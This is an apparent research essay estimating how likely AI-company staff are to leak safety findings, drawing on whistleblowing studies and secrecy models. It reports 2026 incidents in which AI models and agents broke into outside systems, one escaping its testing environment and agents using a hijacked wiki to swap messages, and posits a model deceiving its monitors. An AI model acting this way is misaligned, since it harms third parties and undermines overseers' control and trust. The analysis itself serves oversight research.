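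The study's main weakness is that it includes only frauds that came to light. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, a later paper by the same three economists, estimates how many do not, using the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen in 2002. Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors and faced closer scrutiny, which exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The paper concludes that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. If that applied to the earlier sample, employees would have exposed about 4% of all frauds at large companies. This figure is rough and may be too low, since a fraud that an employee quietly reported to a journalist or short seller would probably be counted as exposed by the media or the short seller.

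### Options, unemployment benefits and secrecy contracts

Three other studies examine particular reasons for silence. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016), by Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal, looks at stock options, which let staff buy shares at a fixed price and become worthless if the share price falls below it. The study compares American companies that had misreported their finances with others. Companies granted more options to ordinary staff while they were misreporting, and misreporting companies that granted more options were less likely to face whistleblowing allegations.

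This could mean that companies buy silence, or that employees protect their own wealth without any plan by the company. It could also have an innocent explanation, since a company with inflated profits tends to have a rising share price and a growing workforce, and such companies often pay in options anyway. Their staff may also be happier and less suspicious. The finding is most relevant to AI companies because equity is a large part of their pay, but an option that could become worthless is a stronger reason for silence than a share that might lose a fifth of its value.

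American states set their own unemployment benefits and change them at different times. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found that after a state made its benefits more generous, employees there filed more complaints about unsafe workplaces with the federal safety regulator. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos attribute the increase to workers standing to lose less money if they were fired.

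This is better evidence about cause than a survey, because workers did not choose the level of benefits. But a state may raise benefits when it elects politicians who sympathise with workers, or when its economy changes, and either could affect complaints in other ways. The complaints were also lawful reports to a regulator with a long-established procedure, so they are more like a report to the California Attorney General than a leak.

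*Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, by Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr, is the study that bears most closely on the problem of confidentiality agreements. It examines laws in California, Illinois and New Jersey that stopped employers from using such agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work. It uses reviews from Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers anonymously. After the laws took effect, reviews in those states became more critical and mentioned harassment more often, relative to reviews elsewhere.

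The three states passed their laws soon after the #MeToo movement began in late 2017, when many people were becoming more willing to talk about harassment. That change may have been greatest in those states, and comparing them with others removes only the part of it that happened everywhere. If the effect is real, though, agreements had been silencing people about conduct that was already illegal, which supports the Institute for Law & AI's view that even unenforceable contracts deter people. However, an anonymous review is easy to post and its criticism is mostly general, so narrower contracts might lead to many more warnings without many more leaked documents.

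### Surveys of AI staff

These studies can't replace asking AI staff the same questions. The interviews behind *Call on AI Companies* can't show what proportion of staff distrust their companies' reporting systems, because campaigners arranged them. AIWI and Coventry University have promised a report on their anonymous survey.

A survey of AI staff comparable to the federal one would have to ask whether respondents had seen an alarming safety finding in the past year, whom they told and how they were treated afterward. Asking whether they would speak up would probably give a figure about twice the true rate. The survey would also need to reach people without strong feelings about whistleblowing. The Merit Systems Protection Board drew a random sample from personnel records, but an outside group can't do that at OpenAI or Anthropic without the company's help. If the company did help, some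 employees wouldn't believe their answers were anonymous.

### What carries over to AI developers

The habit of telling a manager first is probably the finding that best carries over to AI companies. Every survey that asked found it, and the OpenAI employees who emailed executives about weak monitoring before the Hugging Face attack did the same. Believing that someone will act probably matters at AI companies too. A company that visibly delays a model because of a researcher's concern is likely to hear more concerns and have fewer go to journalists.

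The two-thirds reporting rate is harder to apply because it counts only people who had already decided that what they saw was wrong. In the Ethics Resource Center's 2011 survey, fewer than half of the people who had witnessed specific kinds of misconduct said they had seen any when asked in general terms. Those were familiar offences, which are easier to recognise than an ambiguous test result that may not involve any lawbreaking. The most common worries in the federal survey were that there wasn't enough proof and that the problem might not be serious enough, and the San Francisco researcher would have both. The reporting rate for ambiguous findings is therefore likely to be lower than in the surveys.

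However, the scale of the possible harm may make AI insiders more willing to leak. Few federal employees had seen anything that endangered lives, and none of these surveys included a danger on the scale that some AI researchers fear. Someone who believed that a model could kill thousands of people might accept risks that she wouldn't accept to report wasted money. There is little data on such people, and the 97% who said lives would matter to them are not a substitute for it.

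AI staff are also richer than most of the people in these studies. A researcher with several million dollars in cash doesn't need unemployment benefits, and the survey data on financial security suggest that she would be more likely to report. But the 2011 survey measured whether people felt more secure than two years earlier, not how rich they were, and most of the reports it counted went to supervisors. A researcher whose wealth is still in her employer's shares is more like the employees with stock options.

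Finding another job is also easier for AI researchers. Leopold Aschenbrenner prospered after OpenAI fired him, and METR hired Ryan Greenblatt after OpenAI's investigators reportedly suspected him of leaking. Good job prospects make being fired less damaging, but they also make it easy to leave without saying anything. In the 2011 survey, 57% of witnesses who planned to leave within two years reported what they had seen, compared with 70% of those who planned to stay for at least three. An alarmed AI researcher can resign, publish a general warning and start work elsewhere the next month, and several have done roughly that.

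Retaliation against AI company insiders may be more likely than the federal figures suggest. More than half of the federal employees who reported wrongdoing said nobody had identified them, but an AI company could more easily trace the leak of a finding that only a few people had seen.

The biggest difference from other sectors may be that outsiders have fewer ways to discover problems at an AI company. Employees exposed only about one in six of the frauds that came out through people other than the company's own governance. Analysts, short sellers and journalists found many of the others, and a fraudulent company usually has to publish accounts that they can examine. An AI company needn't publish anything about a model it uses only internally. Auditors found 11% of the same group of frauds, and their nearest equivalents in AI are outside evaluators such as METR, which have access to only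 some companies. If AI employees stay as quiet as employees in other industries, fewer outsiders will be able to discover what they don't report.

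## Experiments on who reports wrongdoing

In an experiment, researchers stage the wrongdoing, so they don't have to rely on what people remember or admit. They can also change one circumstance at a time, for example by offering a reward, and see whether more people come forward.

### Recruiting friends for a harmful study

A student at VU University in Amsterdam answers a flyer offering €7 to take part in research. A stern, formally dressed man asks her for the names of a few fellow students. He says that he and an Italian colleague recently kept six people in Rome isolated, unable to see or hear. All six panicked and some hallucinated. Two asked to stop, but the researchers refused because stopping would have spoiled the data.

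The experimenter now wants to repeat the study on students. He asks the participant to write a message persuading the friends she named to sign up. She must use at least two of the words "exciting", "incredible", "great" and "superb", and she can't mention the ill effects. He adds that a university committee is still deciding whether to approve the study and wants to hear from students. He leaves her alone for three minutes to think, then takes her to a room with a computer, a mailbox and the committee's forms. He leaves her there for seven minutes. If she thinks the study is unethical, she can tick a box on a form and post it anonymously.

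Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012), in *To defy or not to defy*, put 149 students through this procedure. The isolation study was not real. They also described the situation in detail to 138 other students and asked what they and the average student at their university would do.

| | What 149 students did | What 138 others said they would do | What those 138 expected of the average student |
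|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the message and reported nothing | 76.5% | 3.6% | 18.8% |
| Refused, but reported nothing | 14.1% | 31.9% | 43.9% |
| Reported the study to the committee | 9.4% | 64.5% | 37.3% |

The students' predictions of their own reporting were about seven times the actual rate, and their predictions for other people were about four times the actual rate. In workplace surveys, the share who say they would report is only about twice the share who do. Bocchiaro and colleagues think people can predict their behaviour in familiar situations but not in strange ones. Discovering that an AI is deceiving its developers would be very strange for most people, so their predictions about whether they would report it may be unreliable.

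People who feel sure that someone would leak a finding may overestimate how likely others are to report it. Suppose ten employees know about a finding and each decides independently whether to report it. If each had a 37.3% chance of doing so, as the students expected of their peers, the chance of at least one report would be 99%. At the actual rate of 9.4%, it would be 63%, which still makes a report more likely than not but leaves much more doubt than the students' estimate implies.

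Only 14 people reported, so the true rate among such students could easily be 6% or 15%. Nine of the 14 had written the message as asked and then reported the man anonymously. Many who obeyed put the responsibility on him, with explanations like "It was expected of me, that's why I continued". Most of those who refused had made up their minds in the first room and then seemed to lose interest in their surroundings, so they may never have considered using the forms. Tests of six personality traits showed no clear difference between the three groups, but too few people refused or reported to rule one out.

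I suspect that 9.4% understates how many people would report if reporting clearly mattered. The committee already knew that long isolation causes suffering, so a student could reasonably have thought that her form would add little. On the other hand, students could report easily, anonymously and without penalty, and none of that is true of sending a company's test records to a newspaper.

The share who obey also depends heavily on the set-up. *Defying Unjust Authority* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2010) reports an earlier experiment in which only 30% of participants obeyed orders to make 15 increasingly hostile comments to someone who kept failing a task. Participants in that experiment had 15 chances to stop and were insulting the victim themselves. The gap between predicted and actual behaviour is better established than either obedience rate, because the psychologist Stanley Milgram found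 a similar gap in his 1960s experiments, in which people gave what they thought were electric shocks.

### Paying whistleblowers and judging them

The Amsterdam students had little to lose or gain by reporting. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) studied what happens when reporting costs or earns people money. They recruited 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and divided them into three-person "firms" and six-person groups that played the public.

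The three members of a firm first worked as a team on tasks such as guessing whether Klee or Kandinsky had painted a picture, and all of them earned money if any one was right. The computer then made one of them the manager. The manager could double a fund that the whole firm shared, either by solving hard multiplications or by "breaking the law", which took $1 from each of the six members of the public. Employees therefore profited from the crime. Before learning what the manager had done, they said whether they would report a manager who broke the law. A report cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7, and the public got nothing back.

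Across sessions, the researchers varied whether a whistleblower received a $5 reward, whether members of the public could send whistleblowers a smiling, neutral or frowning face, and whether the public knew that the manager's crime cost them money or knew only that managers could do wrong. The table shows the share of employees willing to report.

| | Public didn't know it was losing money | Public knew |
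|---|---|---|
| No reward, no faces | 19% | 23% |
| Reward only | 59% | 21% |
| Faces only | 9% | 18% |
| Reward and faces | 40% | 57% |

Overall, about a third of participants would report, including about 17% of those who would lose money by reporting and 46% of those who would gain. The reward did not increase reporting in one case, when the public knew about its losses but couldn't send faces. Butler and colleagues hadn't expected this and speculated that payment had weakened participants' wish to do the right thing.

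The evidence on public judgement is weaker. When the public could send whistleblowers a smile or a frown, employees seemed less likely to report harm the public was unaware of and more likely to report harm it knew about, by about 16 percentage points each way. But each group contained only 20 to 34 employees, and the only clear difference between two groups was the rise from 21% to 57%. Employees who expected disapproval were also wrong, since even when the public didn't know about its losses, more than 70% of its members sent whistleblowers a smile and hardly anyone sent a frown.

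In a separate laboratory experiment, Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, also found that rewards made people more likely to report wrongdoing, as did fines for staying silent and even simple commands to report. Such commands would cost a company or a legislature almost nothing to try.

The closest equivalent to the laboratory reward for the San Francisco researcher is an SEC award, but the SEC pays years later, if at all. There is no legal reward for leaking to a newspaper. Her finding also resembles the cases in which the public couldn't see the harm, because an unreleased model hasn't hurt anyone yet. If she expects people to see her as a traitor rather than a rescuer, she may prefer to stay anonymous or silent, even if most of them would approve.

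### Fairness against loyalty

Reporting a colleague's wrongdoing is fair to the victims but may feel like a betrayal of the colleague. *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) tested whether people are more willing to report wrongdoing just after thinking about fairness.

Researchers paid online workers to write short essays. Half explained why it is more important to be just than loyal, and half argued the opposite. The workers then imagined witnessing seven offences, from the theft of $1 from a tip jar to the fatal stabbing of a shopkeeper, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to report each one. They gave separate ratings for when the offender was a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend and a close relative.

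Those who had written about justice averaged 4.98, against 4.47 for those who had written about loyalty. The researchers repeated the experiment with new people and presented the essays as a separate study, to make participants less likely to guess the experiment's purpose. The gap was smaller this time, with averages of 4.67 and 4.30. In both versions, the essays noticeably affected willingness to report friends and relatives but had almost no effect on willingness to report strangers.

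These reports were all imagined, so Waytz and colleagues also ran a test that seemed real. Another 157 workers wrote about why either fairness or loyalty matters among people doing online jobs. They then had to type out the numbers from one to thirty in English, and saw sloppy work that a previous worker had supposedly submitted. The researchers asked the participants whether this person had broken the rules and whether to bar the person from future studies. On the same seven-point scale, the fairness group averaged 4.36 and the loyalty group 3.72.

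Those differences are modest, and people had written the essays only minutes earlier. An employee's loyalties build up over years, so they may have a larger effect than the essays did, or she may have thought about them enough that a few sentences wouldn't change her mind. The researchers also asked 135 people to recall a real occasion when they had or hadn't reported someone they knew. Those who had reported the person rated fairness as the stronger reason, while loyalty was the stronger reason for those who hadn't. But people may choose flattering reasons afterwards, such as saying they were loyal when they were scared.

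### When several people know

Several people at an AI company usually know about a finding, and each may wait for another to act. Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* with a game in which one player divides a pot of money among the others. Only some of them, the insiders, know how big the pot is, and they can pay a small amount to reveal it.

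Insiders benefit from revealing that a pot is small, because the outsiders might otherwise reject a reasonable offer that looks mean. They have no selfish reason to reveal that a pot is large and the outsiders deserve more. When only one insider could reveal the size, close to 60% did so, whether the pot was small or large. When a second insider could also reveal it, the share fell to 20% for large pots but didn't fall for small ones.

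If two insiders each have a 20% chance of telling and decide independently, the chance that at least one tells is 36%, compared with 60% for one insider alone, so adding a witness in this game made the truth less likely to come out. An earlier version of the study, *Whistleblowing and Diffusion of Responsibility* (Grimm, Choo and colleagues, 2016), concluded that purely altruistic reporting is fragile and that policies should give potential whistleblowers' own group something to gain.

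Game theorists call this problem the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that each of *n* witnesses gains *b* if the finding comes out, and that whoever reports it pays a cost *c*. Each witness reports with probability *p*. In equilibrium a witness is indifferent between reporting and waiting, which happens when the cost equals the benefit multiplied by the chance that nobody else reports:

*c* = *b*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

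If the downside of reporting is half the benefit, a lone witness always reports. With two witnesses, each reports half the time, so the chance of at least one report is 75%. With ten, each reports about 7% of the time, and the chance of at least one report falls to 54%.

Real people don't follow this model exactly. *The volunteer's dilemma explains the bystander effect*, a study of helping, not whistleblowing, found that individuals in larger groups were slower and less likely to help, as the model predicts. But people who needed help got it sooner and more often in larger groups. A mixture of selfish people and a few who help regardless would produce this result, since a larger group is more likely to include one of the helpers.

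Whether a bigger need-to-know group makes a leak more likely therefore depends on how many members would act regardless of what the others did. Restricting a finding to three people leaves fewer potential leakers, but each of the three has less reason to assume that someone else will speak up. Unlike insiders in most laboratory games, employees can also talk to each other and act together, as the thirteen signatories of the 2024 open letter did.

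### What the laboratory leaves out

Participants in these experiments risk a few dollars at most, which probably makes reporting look easier than it is. The harm they can report is also tiny, which has the opposite effect, because a student who wouldn't pay $2.50 to punish a petty cheat might give up a great deal to prevent a disaster.

Most participants were students or anonymous online workers dealing with strangers. They had minutes to decide, no lawyer to consult and no friends at the firm who might lose their jobs. In the Santa Barbara game, only three firms had both a lawbreaking manager and an employee whose report took effect, so nearly all the employees were describing what they would do in a situation that never arose.

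The wrongdoing was also unmistakable. Butler and colleagues told employees that the manager had the option of "breaking the law", and a page of garbled numbers is obviously bad work. The San Francisco researcher's records are far more ambiguous. The experimenters also supplied someone to report to, whereas she would have to find a journalist or an official and persuade them. The experiments therefore provide evidence about the decision to speak, but little about the other steps that lead to a leak.

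### Loyalty to a mission

Many people join AI companies because they believe the company will make a dangerous technology safer, which could make them loyal to it. The Santa Barbara experiment comes closest to testing loyalty to an employer. Its team tasks made firms slightly more cohesive, as measured in a separate game. Employees who owed more of their earnings to their teammates' answers were less willing to report the manager. This is only a correlation, but employees at an AI company could plausibly stay silent out of gratitude to talented colleagues who have made them rich.

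According to Carnegie Mellon University (2022), field research by Patrick Bergemann and Brandy Aven also found that members of close-knit groups are willing to report outsiders but tend to protect each other. A safety team might therefore be quicker to expose the product team's carelessness than its own.

The essay experiments concern loyalty to friends, relatives and fellow workers, not to a cause. Waytz and colleagues acknowledge that loyalty can extend to an organisation or to society, and that a whistleblower may believe she is helping her organisation by exposing a wrong. An employee who joined to make AI safe could see a leak as a betrayal of the mission or as the only way left to serve it, and the experiments don't show which view is more likely.

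The Amsterdam and pot-of-money experiments don't test mission loyalty, because no participant was attached to the wrongdoer. Most of the Amsterdam students complied anyway, so people can stay silent without being loyal to anyone.

None of these experiments tested whether people stay silent to avoid helping a less responsible competitor, a motive that may matter a lot at AI companies. Jacob Coxon said his colleagues at Anthropic think no other company will behave responsibly, and someone who believes that may keep an alarming finding secret. Researchers could test this by adding a second, less honest firm to the Santa Barbara game and letting it profit whenever an employee reports the first.

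## Estimating the chance that a finding gets out

Outsiders can't count the safety findings that AI companies have kept to themselves, but they can estimate how long companies knew about some dangerous events before the public did. In 2026 several companies' models broke into other organisations' computers, mostly during tests. For most of these incidents, outsiders now know roughly when the company found out and when the public did.

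### How long the break-ins of 2026 stayed secret

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When the public knew | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Three break-ins by Anthropic's models | From April | Late July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Three break-ins by Google's Gemini | May | Late July | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal |
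| Break-in by a Meta model | Unclear | When its testing contractor told it | 5 August | The Information |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents' attack on RubyGems, a software library | 11–12 May | Unclear | 11 September | Outside researchers |

The Medicare case is the best documented, because the Australian government later gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. It emailed the Australian agency responsible on 10 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced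 the breach two weeks later and complained about the delay. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records.

OpenAI could have published the Medicare breach sooner, but left it out of the six reports of misbehaviour by its models that it released on 16 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that OpenAI's reporting rules put incidents affecting outsiders on a "Slow Track". The Australian agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement, so the public may not hear soon about a finding that an insider reports to a government.

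Google took longer than OpenAI to confirm its incident publicly. Irregular, the Israeli company that was testing Gemini, told Google about the break-ins in late July, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Google told the three victims and the federal authorities, but confirmed the story publicly only after The Wall Street Journal asked. It did so on 18 September, seven or eight weeks after it found out, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reported Google's reasons for not disclosing the break-ins, which were that they had done no harm and that Gemini had stopped once it realised the companies were real. Some Google staff who knew may have agreed that there was nothing to reveal.

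Anthropic was much faster. After OpenAI's incident, it searched more than 141,000 test runs and published the results on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* adds that two of Anthropic's three victims hadn't noticed anything, so the company might well have been able to keep those break-ins quiet.

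*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI's technical report dates the company's discovery to 20 July, a day before it told the public. In the RubyGems case, a nonprofit called Nightingale Collective worked out that OpenAI's agents were responsible from traces they had left, and OpenAI then confirmed it. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that hundreds of the malicious packages had "oai" in their name or author field.

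Three other break-ins should be counted. OpenAI disclosed one on 4 August, as Hamit (2026) reported in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*. Outside researchers exposed another, in which OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki and used it to swap messages. OpenAI had kept that secret, according to Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*. Anthropic disclosed the third, its fourth case, in September.

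Of these nine disclosures, the companies made three, outside researchers two, journalists two, a victim one and a government one. None is known to have come from an employee, but the two journalists' stories might have, so staff revealed at most two of the nine. According to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, The Information's story on Meta cited "sources", who could have worked for Meta, for Irregular or for the company that Meta's model attacked. The source of the Journal's story about Gemini isn't public.

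These delays are an imperfect guide to the San Francisco researcher's case, in which a model deceived its monitors inside the company. Every break-in had a victim with its own computer logs, and several involved a testing company that worked for all four developers. But a deceptive test result usually leaves no traces on anyone else's servers. If none of her colleagues speaks and the company doesn't publish, there may be nobody left to reveal it. The table also leaves out any break-in that is still secret.

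### The simplest formula

To estimate the chance of a leak, suppose that everyone who knows about a finding is equally likely to leak it in any month, whatever the others do. Let *p* be the chance that one person leaks in one month, *n* the number of people in the need-to-know group, and *t* the number of months. One person stays silent for one month with probability 1 − *p*. For the finding to stay inside, that has to happen *n* × *t* times in a row, so the chance of at least one leak is:

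1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n*·*t*)

The table gives the result over six months, with invented values of *p*.

| Monthly chance that one person leaks | 10 people know | 50 people know | 200 people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 3% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 26% | 70% |
| 1% | 45% | 95% | Over 99% |

If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking per month, each has only about a 0.6% chance of leaking in half a year, but among 200 people a leak in that time is likely. The chance of a leak would reach 50% after almost six years with ten people, and after about three and a half months with 200.

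I chose 0.1% for illustration, but it isn't absurd, since 0.6% of the American federal employees who had seen wrongdoing in the past year said they had told the news media. But telling a reporter about wrongdoing is easier than handing over records.

The value of *p* can't be determined from the Medicare breach because OpenAI hasn't said how many of its staff knew. If 200 people knew for the six weeks before Albanese's announcement, a *p* of 0.1% a month gives about a 25% chance of a leak. If ten knew, the chance was about 1%. Either way, silence was more likely than a leak. The silence of 200 people would be surprising only if *p* were much higher, at around 1% a month.

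### Grimes's model of secret-keeping

The best-known attempt to measure *p* came from a study of conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to know how long a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer could stay secret. Grimes assumed that a leak from any one participant would expose the plot, and that leaks, including accidental ones, happen independently and at random. The chance of exposure after *t* years is then

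*L* = 1 − e^(−*t*·*φ*), where *φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

*N* is the number of people who know the secret, *p* is the chance that a given person among them exposes it in a year, and *φ* is the chance that at least one of them does. For small groups, this formula gives almost the same answer as the simpler one.

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that insiders had exposed: PRISM, the internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis; and faulty forensic science at the FBI. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each secret came out, then worked backwards to a yearly chance. The PRISM secret lasted six years, which implies a yearly chance of at least 11.6%. Dividing that by 30,000 people gives a *p* of about four in a million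 per person.

| Secret | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Chance per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

With the lowest of these values, a plot that needs constant upkeep could involve only about 2,500 people and still have less than a 5% chance of exposure over five years. Grimes thought a faked moon landing would have needed all 411,000 people at NASA, and concluded that it would almost certainly have come out within four years.

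Part of that result comes from Grimes treating *φ*, a probability that can't be higher than 1, as a rate. His model therefore never puts the chance of exposure in the first year above 63%, even if a million people know, which is why his largest conspiracies all take between three and four years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. The flaw has little effect on the estimate for a group of 200.

Readers found a different mistake within days. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that Grimes had used an equation for a constant rate of failure in cases where the number of conspirators shrank over time. As a result, some of his curves rose and then fell, even though the chance that a secret has already got out can't decrease over time.

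Grimes accepted this. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016), published in March 2016, replaces *t*·*φ* with the sum of the risk over the whole period, ∫*φ*(*t*)d*t*, so the chance of exposure can only rise or level off. His main results didn't change because they assumed a constant number of conspirators. He later used the corrected version in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. Applying the model to an AI company also requires the corrected version, because need-to-know groups grow and shrink.

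### Why Grimes's *p* doesn't transfer to AI companies

Suppose 200 people at an AI company know about a finding for six months. Grimes's lowest value of *p* gives a 0.04% chance of a leak, and his highest gives 2.4%. My illustrative figure of 0.1% per person per month gives 70%. The estimates differ so much mainly because Grimes deliberately counted too many people. His 30,000 for PRISM is the entire staff of the National Security Agency, most of whom probably didn't know about the programme. He wanted a lower limit on *p*, which would favour the conspiracy theories.

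His calculation gives higher chances for smaller groups. If 300 people had known about PRISM, each one's yearly chance of exposing it would have been a hundred times higher. If only the 28 hair analysts at the centre of the FBI scandal counted, each one's chance would have been about 0.44% a year, or 0.04% a month, not far below my 0.1%. But Frederic Whitehurst, the FBI scientist who exposed the scandal, complained about much more than hair analysis, so 28 is probably too few.

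How long a secret lasted is also a judgement call. Grimes counted the FBI secret from 1992, when Whitehurst began writing hundreds of letters to his superiors. If he had counted from 1932, when the laboratory opened, his estimate of *p* would have been more than ten times lower.

The sample may bias *p* in the opposite direction. All three secrets came out, and Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that nobody knows how many similar ones never did. Grimes acknowledges that this could make his *p* too high, but thinks his generous estimates of how many people knew each secret more than make up for it. He may be right about PRISM, but nobody can tell how large the bias is without knowing how many secrets were kept.

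Hagen also thinks the three cases are too different to support a general estimate. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, so anyone who looked could prove what had happened, whereas Snowden had to take secret files and leave the country. On the journal's website, another commenter made a similar point, noting that one of the three estimates is more than 50 times the other two. The journal's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none, and that Grimes had used the lowest one.

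An AI company differs from all three. Its staff don't face prison for describing an unclassified test result, which probably raises *p*. They have valuable shares to lose, which probably lowers it, and the result may be much more ambiguous than untreated syphilis. One leak also isn't always enough. Hagen lists confessions about famous assassinations that convinced almost nobody, because outsiders couldn't tell the true ones from the false.

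Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady's argument that a conspiracy succeeds if it stays hidden until the conspirators have what they want. A company that wanted to release a model despite a bad test result would need to keep the result secret for a few months, not 25 years.

### Where the formula goes wrong

Both formulas assume that people decide independently whether to leak. Employees of an AI company share managers, contracts, friends and news, so their chances of leaking rise and fall together. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that the company's culture makes *p* 0.01% or 0.19%. The average is still 0.1%, but for 200 people over six months the chance of a leak is 11% in the first case and 90% in the second. Averaging the two gives about 50%, compared with 70% if *p* were certainly 0.1%. For groups this large, uncertainty about the culture makes a leak less likely than the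 simple formula implies.

One dismissal can change *p* for everyone in the group. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* describes the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea that a conspiracy is "defectible" if the penalty for betraying it is small and the reward is large. Employers can increase the penalty. If a dismissal like OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers halved each person's monthly chance of leaking from 0.1% to 0.05%, the chance of a leak from a group of 200 over six months would fall from 70% to 45%. But a dismissal can also make some people angrier, and those who lose their jobs have less reason to stay quiet. I expect the deterrent effect to be stronger in most companies, at least for a while.

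A company that has suffered a leak can also reduce *n* by letting fewer people see the next finding. If 20 people saw it instead of 200, with *p* still at 0.1%, the chance of a leak over six months would be 11%. If *p* halved as well, the chance would be 6%. The company can't do this for old findings, because the other 180 people already know about them.

Grimes thought that if leaders shrink the group by getting rid of people, the panic might make the rest more likely to talk. In one version of his model, each remaining person's *p* rises as fast as the group shrinks. The two effects roughly cancel out, so getting rid of people doesn't help the leaders keep the secret. That version fits a purge better than it fits a company quietly restricting who can open certain files.

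*p* also probably jumps after a shock. If 50 people each have a 0.02% monthly chance of leaking in normal times, the chance of a leak over six months is 6%. If a model then attacks another company and each person's chance rises to 1% for one month, the chance of a leak in that month alone is 39%. The emails from OpenAI staff about weak monitoring fit this pattern, since they reached The New York Times only after the attack on Hugging Face.

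It is also hard to say who belongs in *n*. Hagen quotes the philosopher M Dentith's objection that none of Grimes's three whistleblowers was a conspirator. They were insiders who came across something at work. An AI company's list of people with access to a finding will leave out an engineer who happens to see an odd file, or a friend who hears about it from an employee.

### A warning or the evidence

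The formula treats every leak as the same kind of event, but a general warning affects outsiders very differently from a set of test records. The five-link chain helps to separate these two kinds of leak. Some links vary from person to person, such as whether someone recognises a finding as alarming. Whether the company deals with the problem is mostly common to all employees, because nearly everyone loses the reason to speak if it does.

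Suppose 50 people have access to the researcher's finding for six months, and that:

- there is a 40% chance that the company fails to deal with it;
- each person has a 50% chance of recognising it as alarming;
- each person who recognises it, and sees that the company has failed, has a 5% chance of telling outsiders something;
- each person who does so has a 10% chance of supplying evidence that convinces them.

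These are guesses. The 5% lies between the 0.6% of federal witnesses who told the media and the roughly 12% of witnesses at American companies who eventually told anyone outside the company. Three of the 18 public disclosures by AI insiders before July 2026 included evidence of what a model did, and the 10% is a little below that share.

If the company fails, each person's chance of giving any warning is 50% × 5%, or 2.5%. The chance that at least one of the 50 does is then 1 − 0.975^50, or 72%. Multiplying by the 40% chance that the company fails gives 29%. Each person is a tenth as likely to provide convincing evidence, which lowers the final figure to about 5%.

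| People with access | Chance of any warning | Chance of convincing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 1% |
| 50 | 29% | 5% |
| 200 | 40% | 16% |

Adding more people can't push either figure above 40%, because in the other 60% of cases the company fixes the problem. The simple formula has no such limit. In reality the chance could exceed 40%, since staff can disagree about whether a fix is good enough.

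The most important guess is the 5% chance that someone speaks to an outsider. It could plausibly be 1% or 20%, whereas the 50% chance that people recognise the problem can at most double. With 50 people, a 1% chance of speaking gives a 9% chance of a warning and a 1% chance of convincing evidence, while a 20% chance of speaking raises these to 40% and 16%.

Convincing people can take time even when the source is the company itself. OpenAI sent its email about the Medicare portal to a public tip inbox that attracted hoaxes and was checked once a day. Nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The agency's own testers didn't confirm the flaw until the fifth day, although OpenAI had described it and offered supporting evidence. An anonymous employee with a vaguer story about an unreleased model could wait much longer, and officials would have no system of their own to test.

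### Compartments and monitoring

Compartmentalisation means dividing secret work so that each person sees only the part they need. It reduces both the number of people who could leak a finding and how much each of them could prove. Hagen cites Fletcher Prouty, a liaison between the American military and the CIA in the early 1960s, on how planners divided secret operations to limit the damage from any one leak.

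Suppose 200 people each know a fragment of the evidence that a model is deceptive, but only ten have seen all of it. If *p* is 0.1% a month, there is a 70% chance that some fragment gets out within six months and a 6% chance that all of the evidence does. An outsider who receives a fragment, such as a strange log from one test, may not know what it means. An employee who has seen only that fragment may not know either, so many of the 200 would never be alarmed enough to leak what they have.

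*n* and *p* aren't independent. A leak from a small group is easier to trace, so a company that shrinks the group will usually also make each member less willing to leak.

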